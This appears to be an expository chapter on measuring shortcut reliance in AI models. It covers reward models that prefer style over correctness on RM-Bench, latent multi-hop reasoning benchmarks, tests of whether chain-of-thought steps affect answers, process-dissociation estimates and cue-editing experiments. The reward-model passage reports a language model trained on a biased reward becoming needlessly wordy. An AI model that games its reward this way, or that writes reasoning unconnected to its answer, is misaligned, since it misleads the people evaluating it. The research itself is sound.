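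Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set style against substance by writing every response in three styles. For 1,327 prompts about general facts, mathematics, code and safety, they obtained a good response and a bad one, such as a correct and an incorrect solution. A language model then rewrote each as a short answer, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and other formatting. Pairing each good version with each bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

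- *Easy*: the good response has the richer style, so a preference for style gives the right answer.
- *Normal*: both have the same style, so that preference can't decide between them.
- *Hard*: the bad response has the richer style.

In the terms used above, these are aligned inputs, inputs where the shortcut can't be applied, and conflict inputs. HANS has no equivalent of the Normal group, which measures how well a model judges content when style neither helps nor hinders it.

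The first two rows of the table describe imaginary models. The next two come from Liu and colleagues, and the three after that come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models trained on at least 26 million carefully checked pairs. The last two come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a model based on Google's Gemma 2 with and without a correction for style.

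| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only style (imaginary) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Judges only content (imaginary) | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
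| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, more data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, corrected | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The first Skywork model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, and that average matches the imaginary model that ignores style, but its Hard score is worse than chance. Its Hard scores in mathematics and code were lower still, at 28.4 and 30.7 per cent, although the three styles differ less in length there than in general conversation. This is probably because the model was poor at telling right from wrong solutions, so even a modest preference for style could determine its choice. A blend of the two signals would produce this pattern without any switch between mechanisms.

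SOLAR's results show why the Hard score shouldn't be read alone. Its 69.4 per cent on Hard looks excellent for its time, but it did worse on Easy, so it also seems to have a style preference, but in the opposite direction, towards short, plain answers.

The two Gemma models have practically the same average. Wang and colleagues corrected the second by estimating how each training pair affected the Easy, Normal and Hard scores, then giving more weight to pairs that would raise Hard at the expense of Easy. Hard rose 14 points and Easy fell 14, while Normal barely moved. The corrected model relies less on style but is no better at judging content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for other existing methods, which consistently raised Hard scores and lowered Easy ones. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, by contrast, improved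 in all three groups, and the 22-point rise in Normal over the best Skywork model of 2024 must come from better judgement of content.

RM-Bench scores only correctness, so it may penalise some reasonable preferences. A correct one-line answer can be less useful than a full explanation with one mistake. The rewriting could also have removed part of what made the good response good.

Newer reward models can still rely on shortcuts even when the best scores are high. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and on a conflict set they built from real human votes between chatbot responses. The models averaged 52.5 per cent on the Hard comparisons and 32.8 per cent on the conflict set. The model with the best Hard score, 60.0 per cent, scored 22.9 per cent on the conflict set. The lower scores are partly due to noise, because votes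 are noisier labels than checked solutions and a conflict set concentrates that noise. But when the researchers used one of the five to train a small language model, the language model's average response grew from 274 to 331 words, and a separate AI judge rated its answers as more needlessly wordy and hardly any better.

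## Sorting inputs by whether the intended mechanism can run

HANS and VQA-CE sort inputs by whether a shortcut gives the right answer, mostly without checking whether a model could also answer as intended. Sometimes a model lacks the knowledge to do so. For example, a model that has never learned which country Hamlet comes from can't work out that country's capital, so its wrong answer reflects ignorance and isn't evidence about shortcuts. Evaluators can catch such cases by testing the intended mechanism's prerequisites separately.

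Some prerequisites are facts, which the evaluator can ask for one at a time. Others are steps, such as counting the letters in a name, which the evaluator can test separately by supplying everything else needed. With images, the prerequisite is usually a visible signal. For example, an evaluator could mask the chest drain in an X-ray and show the image to radiologists to find out whether they can see a collapsed lung without that clue.

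A signal missing from the input affects every model alike. But models differ in the facts and skills they have, so the intended mechanism may be able to run in one model and not in another on the same question.

Ignorance can't explain a wrong answer when the model has every prerequisite. A model that answers correctly while missing a prerequisite must have guessed or used another route.

### Combining two facts without writing the middle one

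Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended mechanism is to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the 1984 Games were in the United States. Researchers call each of these steps a hop, and the item that links the two facts, here 1984, the bridge. They call the reasoning latent if the model has to answer immediately, without writing down the bridge.

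A model could also get this question right without making either hop. Johansson is American, so her name often appears near "United States", and the United States is a reasonable guess for an Olympic host anyway.

Yang and colleagues (2024) built a test set called SOCRATES to exclude such routes. An item counts towards a model's score only if it passes three filters:

1. The model answers both single questions correctly when asked them separately.
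2. The subject and the final answer never appear together in a search of 4.8 billion documents, which stand in for the model's own training data.
3. The model stops giving the right answer in a partial-input test, which here deletes key information such as Johansson's name.

The first filter checks that the intended mechanism has the facts it needs, and the other two check that the obvious shortcuts don't work. The Johansson question would presumably fail the second filter. The document search can't rule out a shortcut completely, because a model may have trained on other documents or may link the subject to the answer through something that appears with both.

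The score is the share of the remaining items that the model gets right, which can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 1,000 two-hop questions correctly, all of them by combining facts, so both have an accuracy of 9 per cent. If the first model knows both facts for 900 questions and the second for only 300, the first combines the facts it knows 10 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent.

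Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, all of them now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 per cent on latent reasoning when the bridge was a country and 6.7 per cent when it was a year. Its overall score of 8.4 per cent hides this difference and makes the model look almost incapable of latent reasoning.

The overall figure is so close to the figure for years because about 96 per cent of the items in the dataset have a year as the bridge. If Claude's remaining items had the same mix, its accuracy $x$ on everything other than years must satisfy

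$$0.96 \times 6.7\% + 0.04\,x = 8.4\%,$$

which gives about 49 per cent. A perfect score on countries would have raised the overall figure by less than a point. With countries and years weighted equally, the same model would score about 45 per cent. SOCRATES filters its items with unusual care, and its average still mostly measures one kind of question.

Scores on unfiltered data were roughly three times as high. Shortcuts probably explain only part of this difference. A subject and an answer that appear together in some document are probably better known than a pair that never does, so the filter may also remove the questions on which the intended mechanism works best.

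### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Models often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a small example with 20 two-hop questions and three models of one to two billion parameters. The models could recall nearly every individual fact, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions correctly. Their typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that they completed only the first hop.

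Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause by training a small transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in two-hop combinations. The model eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had appeared in a combination during training, but it kept failing, however long training ran, when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

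Their explanation depends on which layers look up each fact. When the model gets a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. Training never required the upper layers to look up a fact that appeared only on its own.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on the missing facts, presented as internal activity instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although the training included no two-hop examples. Accuracy also rose when they sent the activity through the same layers twice, so that both hops could use the same stored facts.

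Zhang and colleagues' model would pass the first filter in SOCRATES because it answers both single questions correctly, even though the second fact isn't stored where the two-hop mechanism needs it.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues found a similar limit in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some people appeared only in their own biographies. For others, the training text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The best mixture of training text gave 76 per cent accuracy on new two-hop questions about the second group, but accuracy for the first group never rose above 2 per cent.

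The single-fact scores show which of these failures are informative. In one version, a GPT-2 model scored 1 per cent on two-hop questions about the first group, but it also scored only 40 per cent on single facts about them. A model with a design like Llama's, trained on the same kind of text, scored 99 per cent on the single facts and still scored 1 per cent on the two-hop questions. The second result is much better evidence that the model can't combine facts it has learned.

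If real models have the same limit, it may help explain the gap in SOCRATES, because ordinary text probably uses countries to link facts far more often than it uses years. But results from invented worlds may not carry over. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) points out that controlled studies of this kind train a model only on its final answers, while language models learn to predict every word. And in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts they had been taught, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Memory and shortcuts can't explain those successes, because nobody had written about the invented fact before.

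When a question supplies the facts, the model doesn't need to have stored them, but it must still reason through the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest ordinary transformers, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of background text.

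### Newer models

Much larger models can now do this fairly well. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, January 2026) tests models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The facts in each question are unrelated, so a document is unlikely to mention them together. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

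| Correct answers without written reasoning | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Many of these questions have a year or another number as the bridge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on that kind of question in SOCRATES. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the questions and filters differ.

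The figures for Opus and Gemini come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. These numbers contain no information but give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17 per cent. Gemini's result is less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off its reasoning, so marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the score at a bit less than 10 per cent.

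Greenblatt checked the prerequisites on a different model, Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7 per cent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. These are good tests of whether Opus 4.5 knew the facts and could carry out the steps. They don't establish that GPT-4 knew the same facts, so GPT-4 may have failed some questions because it lacked the facts.

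By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage longer chains. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. One question starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. Subramani varied how the question identified the capital.

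| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a hop to the one above, so it also tests a prerequisite for the row below. Astra can clearly do everything the first row requires. Its accuracy falls from 62 to 20 per cent when it also has to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm, which isn't an obscure fact, so the length of the chain seems to be the problem. (The difference between 70 and 62 per cent could easily be chance.) Sol already fails most of the time on the shortest version, so its zeros further down are weak evidence of how it handles longer chains.

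Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The prompts aren't a systematic sample, and Subramani notes that Astra may sometimes skip a step. Even so, the 2024 view that models can hardly reason this way is out of date.

The reason Astra improved is less clear. Subramani suspects looping, in which a model passes its internal activity through the same layers more than once and so gets another chance to recall a fact. That would fit with Zhang and colleagues' small model, which improved when it used its layers twice. But Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, argues that making a model larger would also move work out of the written reasoning.

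### What a prerequisite check can get wrong

Filtering questions by which facts each model can recall gives each model a different test. A weak model may recall only the most famous facts, which may also be the easiest to combine, while a strong model is also tested on combining obscure ones. The strong model could then score lower overall even if it does better on every question that passes the filter for both models.

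SOCRATES deals with this by also comparing models on a common subset of items. This comparison is fair, but the subset shrinks as more models are added. If 41 models each failed the filters on a different random tenth of the items, only about 1 per cent would be left for all of them. Real models tend to miss the same obscure facts, so more items would remain, but they would mostly be about well-known things.

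The choice of facts can change how models compare. When Greenblatt switched to facts that seemed more familiar, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent on two hops and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 53, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to 1. The familiar set also had fewer types of question, so familiarity may not be the only reason. An evaluator should therefore report scores on both the common subset and each model's own set, with the number of items in each. The common subset is better for ranking models, while a model's own set better shows how widely it can use what it knows.

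A model can also fail a prerequisite test for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. It may encode the fact but misread the question, refuse to answer, or give a correct name that the scoring program doesn't recognise. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, rewording the combined questions raised one model's score from 12 to 14 out of 20 and lowered another's from 12 to 11. Scores on single-fact questions presumably depend on wording too.

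If such failures are random, dropping the affected items only makes the test smaller. They do more damage when the evaluator treats a right answer as a sign of a shortcut because the model failed a test for one of the facts. Suppose a model knows both facts for all of 1,000 questions and combines them correctly 60 per cent of the time. If each single-fact test wrongly fails 5 per cent of the time, the model will seem to lack a fact for about 98 questions. It will still get about 59 of those right, and the evaluator will mistake all 59 for shortcuts.

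The evaluator can reduce the error by asking for each fact in several wordings and counting it as missing only if the model fails every version. A better check is to supply the fact that seems to be missing. If the model's answer to the full question goes from wrong to right, the model probably lacked that fact. If the answer was already right, supplying the fact can't improve it, so the evaluator has to look for the shortcut directly.

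Errors in the other direction are harder to catch. A model may pass by chance, particularly if the fact has few possible values. It may also store the fact in a form that the mechanism can't use, as Zhang and colleagues' transformer did.

### When written reasoning affects the answer

A model that writes out its steps doesn't need to hold the bridge in its internal activity, but it still needs the other prerequisites. *Omanic* (2026), a test built from four-hop questions, found that written reasoning helped less when models lacked some of the facts. Written steps also don't show that the model used them, since a model that can combine facts internally may write out reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

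Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested for this by putting mistakes into models' reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step by altering a number or inserting a false claim, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. If the final answer was still right, the altered step hadn't determined it. They counted the error as having propagated if the answer became wrong, and they take this as evidence that the written steps causally affected the answer.

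The main model was Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), its accuracy was 86.5 per cent and errors propagated in 3.9 per cent of cases. The corresponding figures were 74.8 and 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), and 57.9 and 40.9 per cent on a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH). So on easy problems the written steps mostly did not affect the answer, and on harder ones the model depended on them more.

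Jia and Mu at first altered numbers in the mathematics problems and used false claims elsewhere, so the three sets differ in the kind of change as well as in difficulty. They therefore tried both kinds of change on easy and hard arithmetic.

| Errors that propagated | School mathematics | Hard arithmetic (from BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

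Difficulty matters in both rows. Over all 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation their statistical model explained to difficulty, and only 0.8 per cent to the kind of change. That pooled figure hides the 46-point difference that the kind of change makes in the right-hand column, because hard arithmetic supplied only about 5 per cent of the continuations and so had little influence on the total.

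The cleanest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, because every question has four options and Jia and Mu made the same kinds of change throughout. Errors generally propagated more often in harder subjects. The rate was 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model followed the altered step. On two other hard tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, altered numbers still led to wrong answers 16 to 19 per cent of the time, though Jia and Mu describe those changes as off-topic noise. Some hard questions may be so close to the model's limit that any disturbance upsets it. The automatic scoring also inflated the rate on BBH, where it marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors had propagated in 24 per cent of BBH cases, compared with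 44 per cent according to the automatic labels. The order survived, with 15 per cent for MMLU and none for school mathematics. (Keeping only questions that the model first answered correctly introduces a bias of its own.)

The pattern also held for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the third model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained specifically for reasoning, far fewer errors propagated. Jia and Mu treat it as a partial exception because errors propagated less often on MMLU (2.7 per cent) than on school mathematics (5.1 per cent). But the model was also more accurate on MMLU (52.4 per cent) than on school mathematics (38.5 per cent). On BBH, its accuracy was lowest, at 20.2 per cent, and errors propagated most often, at 16.8 per cent. Across the three sets, then, errors propagated more often where the model was less accurate, as expected.

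Difficulty in this sense depends on the model, so the questions on which written steps matter will probably change as models improve. Jia and Mu tested only models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. A larger model like Astra, which can do several hops without writing them out, might ignore its written steps on questions where Gemma relied on them.

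## Estimating how often each mechanism is used

Scores on aligned and conflict inputs show where a model fails. With some assumptions, an evaluator can also use these scores to estimate how often the intended mechanism determines the answer. An evaluator who can edit the inputs can measure reliance on a cue more directly.

### Process dissociation

The psychologist Larry Jacoby published the estimation method, process dissociation, in 1991. People may recognise a word from an earlier list because they remember seeing it or because it feels familiar, and no test isolates either process (Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*). Jacoby therefore compared a test in which both processes led to the same response with one in which they led to opposite responses.

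*What Mistakes Disclose* (Payne, 2008) applies the idea to a task in which people briefly saw a black or white face and then judged whether an object was a gun or a tool. When a gun followed a black face, both seeing the object properly and following a racial stereotype led to the answer "gun". When a tool followed a black face, only the stereotype led to that answer.

For a classifier, let $C$ be the probability that the intended mechanism settles the answer. Let $S$ be the probability that the shortcut settles it when the intended mechanism does not. Then

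$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{aligned}) = C + (1-C)S, \qquad P(\text{shortcut's answer} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-C)S.$$

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives $C$, and dividing the second rate by $1-C$ gives $S$. The table shows this calculation for the cow and camel model, which classifies by shape in close-ups and by background in distant shots.

| Photographs | Right when aligned | Follows background in conflict | $C$ | $S$ |
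|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.2% | 42.0% | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Close-ups | 97.0% | 3.3% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Distant shots | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The pooled $C$ of 0.56 describes neither kind of photograph. It equals the weighted average of 0.94 for close-ups and 0 for distant shots only because close-ups make up 60 per cent of both the aligned and the conflict photographs. If 40 of the 50 conflict photographs were distant shots, instead of 20, the pooled $C$ would drop to 0.18 without any change in the model. Psychologists face a similar problem when they pool data from different people. In *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024) note that these models usually describe one person's mental processes, although researchers often fit them to pooled data, and examine when pooling makes sense.

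$S$ is harder to interpret. With two possible answers, a model that guesses whenever the intended mechanism fails has an $S$ of 0.5, so the 0.53 for close-ups is not evidence of a shortcut. That estimate also rests on a single error in 30 conflict photographs, which is compatible with values from about 0.2 to 0.85. If a model gets every aligned input right, even one conflict error makes $S$ equal 1. Payne advises against very easy or very hard tasks, because they may violate the assumptions behind the equations.

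The estimates can still be informative. BERT scored 95 per cent on the aligned word-overlap pairs in HANS and 16 per cent on the conflicting ones, which gives a $C$ of 0.11 and an $S$ of 0.94. The online workers scored 75 and 77 per cent, which gives a $C$ of 0.52 and an $S$ of 0.48. Their $S$ is about what guessing would produce.

### What the equations assume

The subtraction works only if $C$ and $S$ are the same on aligned and conflict inputs, an assumption that psychologists call invariance. This could easily fail for photographs, since a camel is harder to see against sand than against grass. Suppose the intended mechanism decides 60 per cent of aligned inputs and 80 per cent of conflict inputs, and $S$ is 0.9 on both. The model would be right on 96 per cent of aligned inputs and follow the shortcut on 18 per cent of conflict inputs. Subtracting gives an estimated $C$ of 0.78, which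 is close to the true 0.8 for conflict inputs but much higher than the true 0.6 for aligned ones.

The two scores rarely reveal such a failure, because two equations with two unknowns nearly always have a solution. *The invariance assumption in process-dissociation models* (Klauer, Dittrich and colleagues, 2015) tested invariance in three areas, including the gun task and the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. It found strong violations in several cases, according to *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer).

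Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested a related model of how people answer moral dilemmas by letting participants skip a question. Skipping served as a third response, which gave them enough data to estimate the probabilities separately in each condition. Invariance across conditions failed again. An evaluator could offer a language model a "cannot tell" option for the same purpose, but would instead have to assume that the language model chooses it only when neither mechanism has settled the answer.

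Jacoby also assumed that the two processes are independent. Estimating $C$ doesn't require this, because the subtraction removes every case that the shortcut decides, whether or not those cases are related to the intended mechanism's failures. Independence matters if an evaluator treats $S$ as the shortcut's general strength. If the intended mechanism fails only in photographs with a prominent background, $S$ could be close to 1 even though most photographs have no background the model could use.

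Psychologists have argued for decades about whether recollection and automatic memory are independent. In *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, Curran and Hintzman (1995) found that showing people words for longer raised estimated recollection but lowered estimated automatic memory, which they called paradoxical. The two estimates were also correlated. Jacoby replied that the instructions had encouraged people to complete a word with whatever came to mind and then check whether they recognised it. With instructions that discouraged checking, the results fitted the independence assumption. Jacoby and a colleague also argued that averaging over people or words can create correlations that do not exist on individual trials.

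Supporters of the independence assumption cite experiments that change only one estimate. In a review of 20 studies described by Balota, factors such as divided attention changed recollection by 0.24 on average and familiarity by 0.002. Payne argues that such one-sided effects would be hard to find if the processes were strongly linked. But Curran and Hintzman point out that a failure of independence can produce artificial differences between the estimates, which weakens this evidence.

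The equations also assume an order, in which the shortcut acts only when the intended mechanism has failed. Payne reports that this order fits the gun task, but that the reverse order fits the Stroop task better. The reverse order also describes the cow and camel model, which uses the background whenever it can. Let $S'$ be the probability that the background settles the answer, and $C'$ the probability that shape gives the right answer when the background doesn't settle it. Then

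$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{aligned}) = S' + (1-S')C', \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-S')C'.$$

The pooled scores are 98.2 and 58 per cent, so $S'$ is 0.40 and $C'$ is 0.97. These match the share of distant shots and the model's accuracy on close-ups, respectively. The intended mechanism therefore looks either mediocre or excellent from the same two scores, depending on the assumed order.

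Process dissociation also cannot distinguish switching from blending. The earlier blend and switch each got two of the three kinds of conflict photograph right. If there are equal numbers of each kind and both are always right on aligned inputs, both have a $C$ of 0.67. For the blend, $C$ is the share of photographs in which changing the background cannot change the answer.

### Changing only the cue

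An evaluator can avoid the invariance assumption by changing only the cue in each input and checking whether the answer changes. This test doesn't require labels or naturally occurring conflict inputs. The evaluator should record the rate of changed answers separately for each suspected regime.

In the cow and camel example, swapping grass and sand would change the answer in every distant shot and in no close-up. The pooled rate of 40 per cent would again match neither group. Unlike $1-C$, the rate for close-ups would not include the model's occasional mistakes about shape.

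Editing a photograph may also leave visible seams or change the lighting, so the evaluator needs a control, such as replacing one grassy background with another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested suspected cues by comparing their effects with those of ordinary image changes such as crops and flips. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits that used the same operation as the real edits. After seeing this problem, Alavi switched to same-operation edits as the control, and the test confirmed none of the harmless edits.

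Whether the answer changes is also a coarse measure. When Alavi gave networks eight cues that usually agreed, changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a test based on changes in the network's output score found all eight cues. An evaluator should record changes in both the answer and the score.

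Automatic editing tools sometimes fail to change the cue, which makes reliance look too low. Only 14 to 43 per cent of Alavi's accepted AI-generated edits switched the type of background. If 30 per cent of edits work, a model that always follows the background will change its answer only 30 per cent of the time.

Other edits accidentally change what makes the answer right, so a changed answer may be correct. If a fraction $\delta$ of accepted edits have this fault and answers change on a fraction $g$ of all accepted edits, the rate on valid edits must lie between

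$$\frac{g-\delta}{1-\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{g}{1-\delta},$$

with 0 and 1 as outer limits. If 40 per cent of answers change and 10 per cent of edits are faulty, the true rate is between 33 and 44 per cent. Alavi uses the upper limit to bound a model's error on edited inputs, and estimates $\delta$ by having a sample of edits checked. Even if a check of 50 edits finds no faults, the 95 per cent upper limit on $\delta$ is 5.8 per cent.

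### Comparing recordings with and without a cue

Clean edits are not always available. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, instead compared separate recordings, some with a cue and some without. They paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the accompanying sound and another on target clips without it, then tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip.

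They report the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips correctly classified as something else. The other clips were identical in both test sets, so any change in the average came from the target clips, whose share changed by twice as much as the average. The table therefore shows double the reported change, in percentage points, when the cue was absent.

| Target and cue | Trained with the cue | Trained without it | Difference |
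|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | −15 | +20 | −35 |
| Dog, clock | +1 | +7 | −6 |
| Bird, wind | −35 | −17 | −19 |
| Car, male speech | −26 | −1 | −25 |
| Liquid, female speech | −54 | 0 | −54 |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude from the first column of figures that the classifiers learned every shortcut except the one from clocks to dogs. But the target clips in the two test sets are different recordings, and one set may be easier. The classifiers trained without the cue provide a check. A classifier that had not learned to use wind still recognised fewer birds in the clips without wind, so about half of the drop for birds probably reflects harder clips. Applause was easier to recognise without laughter over it, so the first column understates the reliance on laughter.

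The adjusted differences are imprecise because each test set had only about 50 target clips. If errors in the four underlying scores were independent, the margin of error would be roughly 25 points, larger than the difference for birds and about equal to the difference for cars. The shared clips probably make the real margins smaller.

Bolaños and colleagues also edited single clips. They masked 100-millisecond segments to find the ones that most affected the classifier's output, then silenced everything else and had six audio-language models describe what remained. The models identified laughter, male speech and speaking for three of the learned shortcuts, but they described wind more vaguely as "continuous sound" and never mentioned a clock.

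### Several cues at once

An edit that removes one cue may leave others in place. With $k$ cues that can each agree or conflict with the label, there are $2^k$ groups of inputs to score, which means four groups for two cues and 256 for eight. Alavi analyses what happens to these groups when developers train a model on edited inputs to stop it relying on some of the cues.

In Alavi's simplified linear model, every feature votes with a fixed strength. For a feature that is right with probability $\rho$, one version of the theory sets that strength at $\ln(\rho/(1-\rho))$. Training on inputs in which a cue varies at random removes that cue's vote. The model is right about a group if

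$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{conflict}} s_j > 0,$$

where $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the intended feature and the sums include only the cues that training has not removed.

Suppose the intended feature has a strength of 2, the background 2.5 and a watermark 1. The table gives the total vote for each group, where a negative number means a wrong answer.

| Conflicting cue | No edits | Watermark edited | Background edited |
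|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Watermark | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Background | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Both | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing the watermark's contribution makes the model misclassify the third group, where an aligned watermark had helped the intended feature outweigh the background. The lowest total still rises, from −1.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as edits cover more cues, although accuracy on particular groups can. Edits don't always need to cover every cue. Editing only the background is enough here, because the intended feature is stronger than the watermark.

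Deep networks mostly behaved as predicted. Alavi trained them to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues, each of which agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time, and scored all 16 groups after every combination of edits. Without edits, accuracy was 99.2 per cent on familiar data and zero on the worst group. With all four cues covered, accuracy on the worst group reached 70.9 per cent. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6 per cent were in the predicted direction. One prediction failed. Covering another cue should not have affected groups whose conflicting cues were all covered already, but it lowered their accuracy by 8.5 points. The animals were hard to recognise in these images, and the networks had been getting some answers right because of cues that agreed with the label.

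The effect was smaller in bird photographs that had both a background and a watermark as cues. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background conflicted, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 85.8 per cent. An evaluator who scored only those images would have concluded that covering the watermark made the model worse.

Faulty edits do more damage in training than in measurement, because they teach the model that the intended feature is unreliable. In the example above, a feature with a strength of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time. With the background covered, the feature must still be right more than 73 per cent of the time to outweigh the watermark, so training can tolerate faults in just under 20 per cent of the edits. With both cues covered, training can tolerate faults in just under 50 per cent.

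Real networks tolerated fewer faulty edits than the 10 per cent the theory had predicted. When Alavi covered only the background in the bird photographs and made 5 per cent of the edits faulty, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. A correction for the unequal numbers of land and water birds lowers the predicted tolerance to 3 per cent, but Alavi derived it after seeing the original prediction fail.

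### Keeping only the correct answers

Evaluators sometimes edit only the inputs that a model first answered correctly, as Jia and Mu did when they put mistakes into written reasoning. Correct answers may over-represent one mechanism, though the restriction seems sensible because there is less to learn from corrupting an answer that was already wrong.

The cow and camel model is right on 29 of its 50 conflict photographs, and all 29 are close-ups. Changing the background in those 29 would not change any answers, so a test that used only them would make the model seem to ignore backgrounds. Changing the background in all 50 would change 40 per cent of the answers. On aligned photographs, testing only those the model gets right hardly affects the estimate, because the shortcut gives right answers there too.

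Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of this bias. Let $A$ be 1 if the model responds properly to an edit and 0 otherwise, and let $K$ be 1 if its original answer was right. The proportion of proper responses is $E[A]$ over all inputs and $E[AK]/E[K]$ over those with right answers. The difference is

$$\frac{E[AK]}{E[K]} - E[A] = \frac{E[AK]-E[A]\,E[K]}{E[K]} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,K)}{P(K=1)}.$$

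The filter therefore introduces no bias if proper responses are equally common among right and wrong answers. On the conflict photographs, the proper response is to ignore the background. There, $E[A]$ is 0.6, while $E[K]$ and $E[AK]$ are both 0.58, so the gap is 0.4 and the filter raises the apparent rate from 60 to 100 per cent.

Pan and Pan identify two ways such a gap can arise. Hard problems may lower both accuracy and the rate of proper responses, so the filter selects easy problems. Or a model may have two routes to a right answer, and the filter changes the mix of routes.

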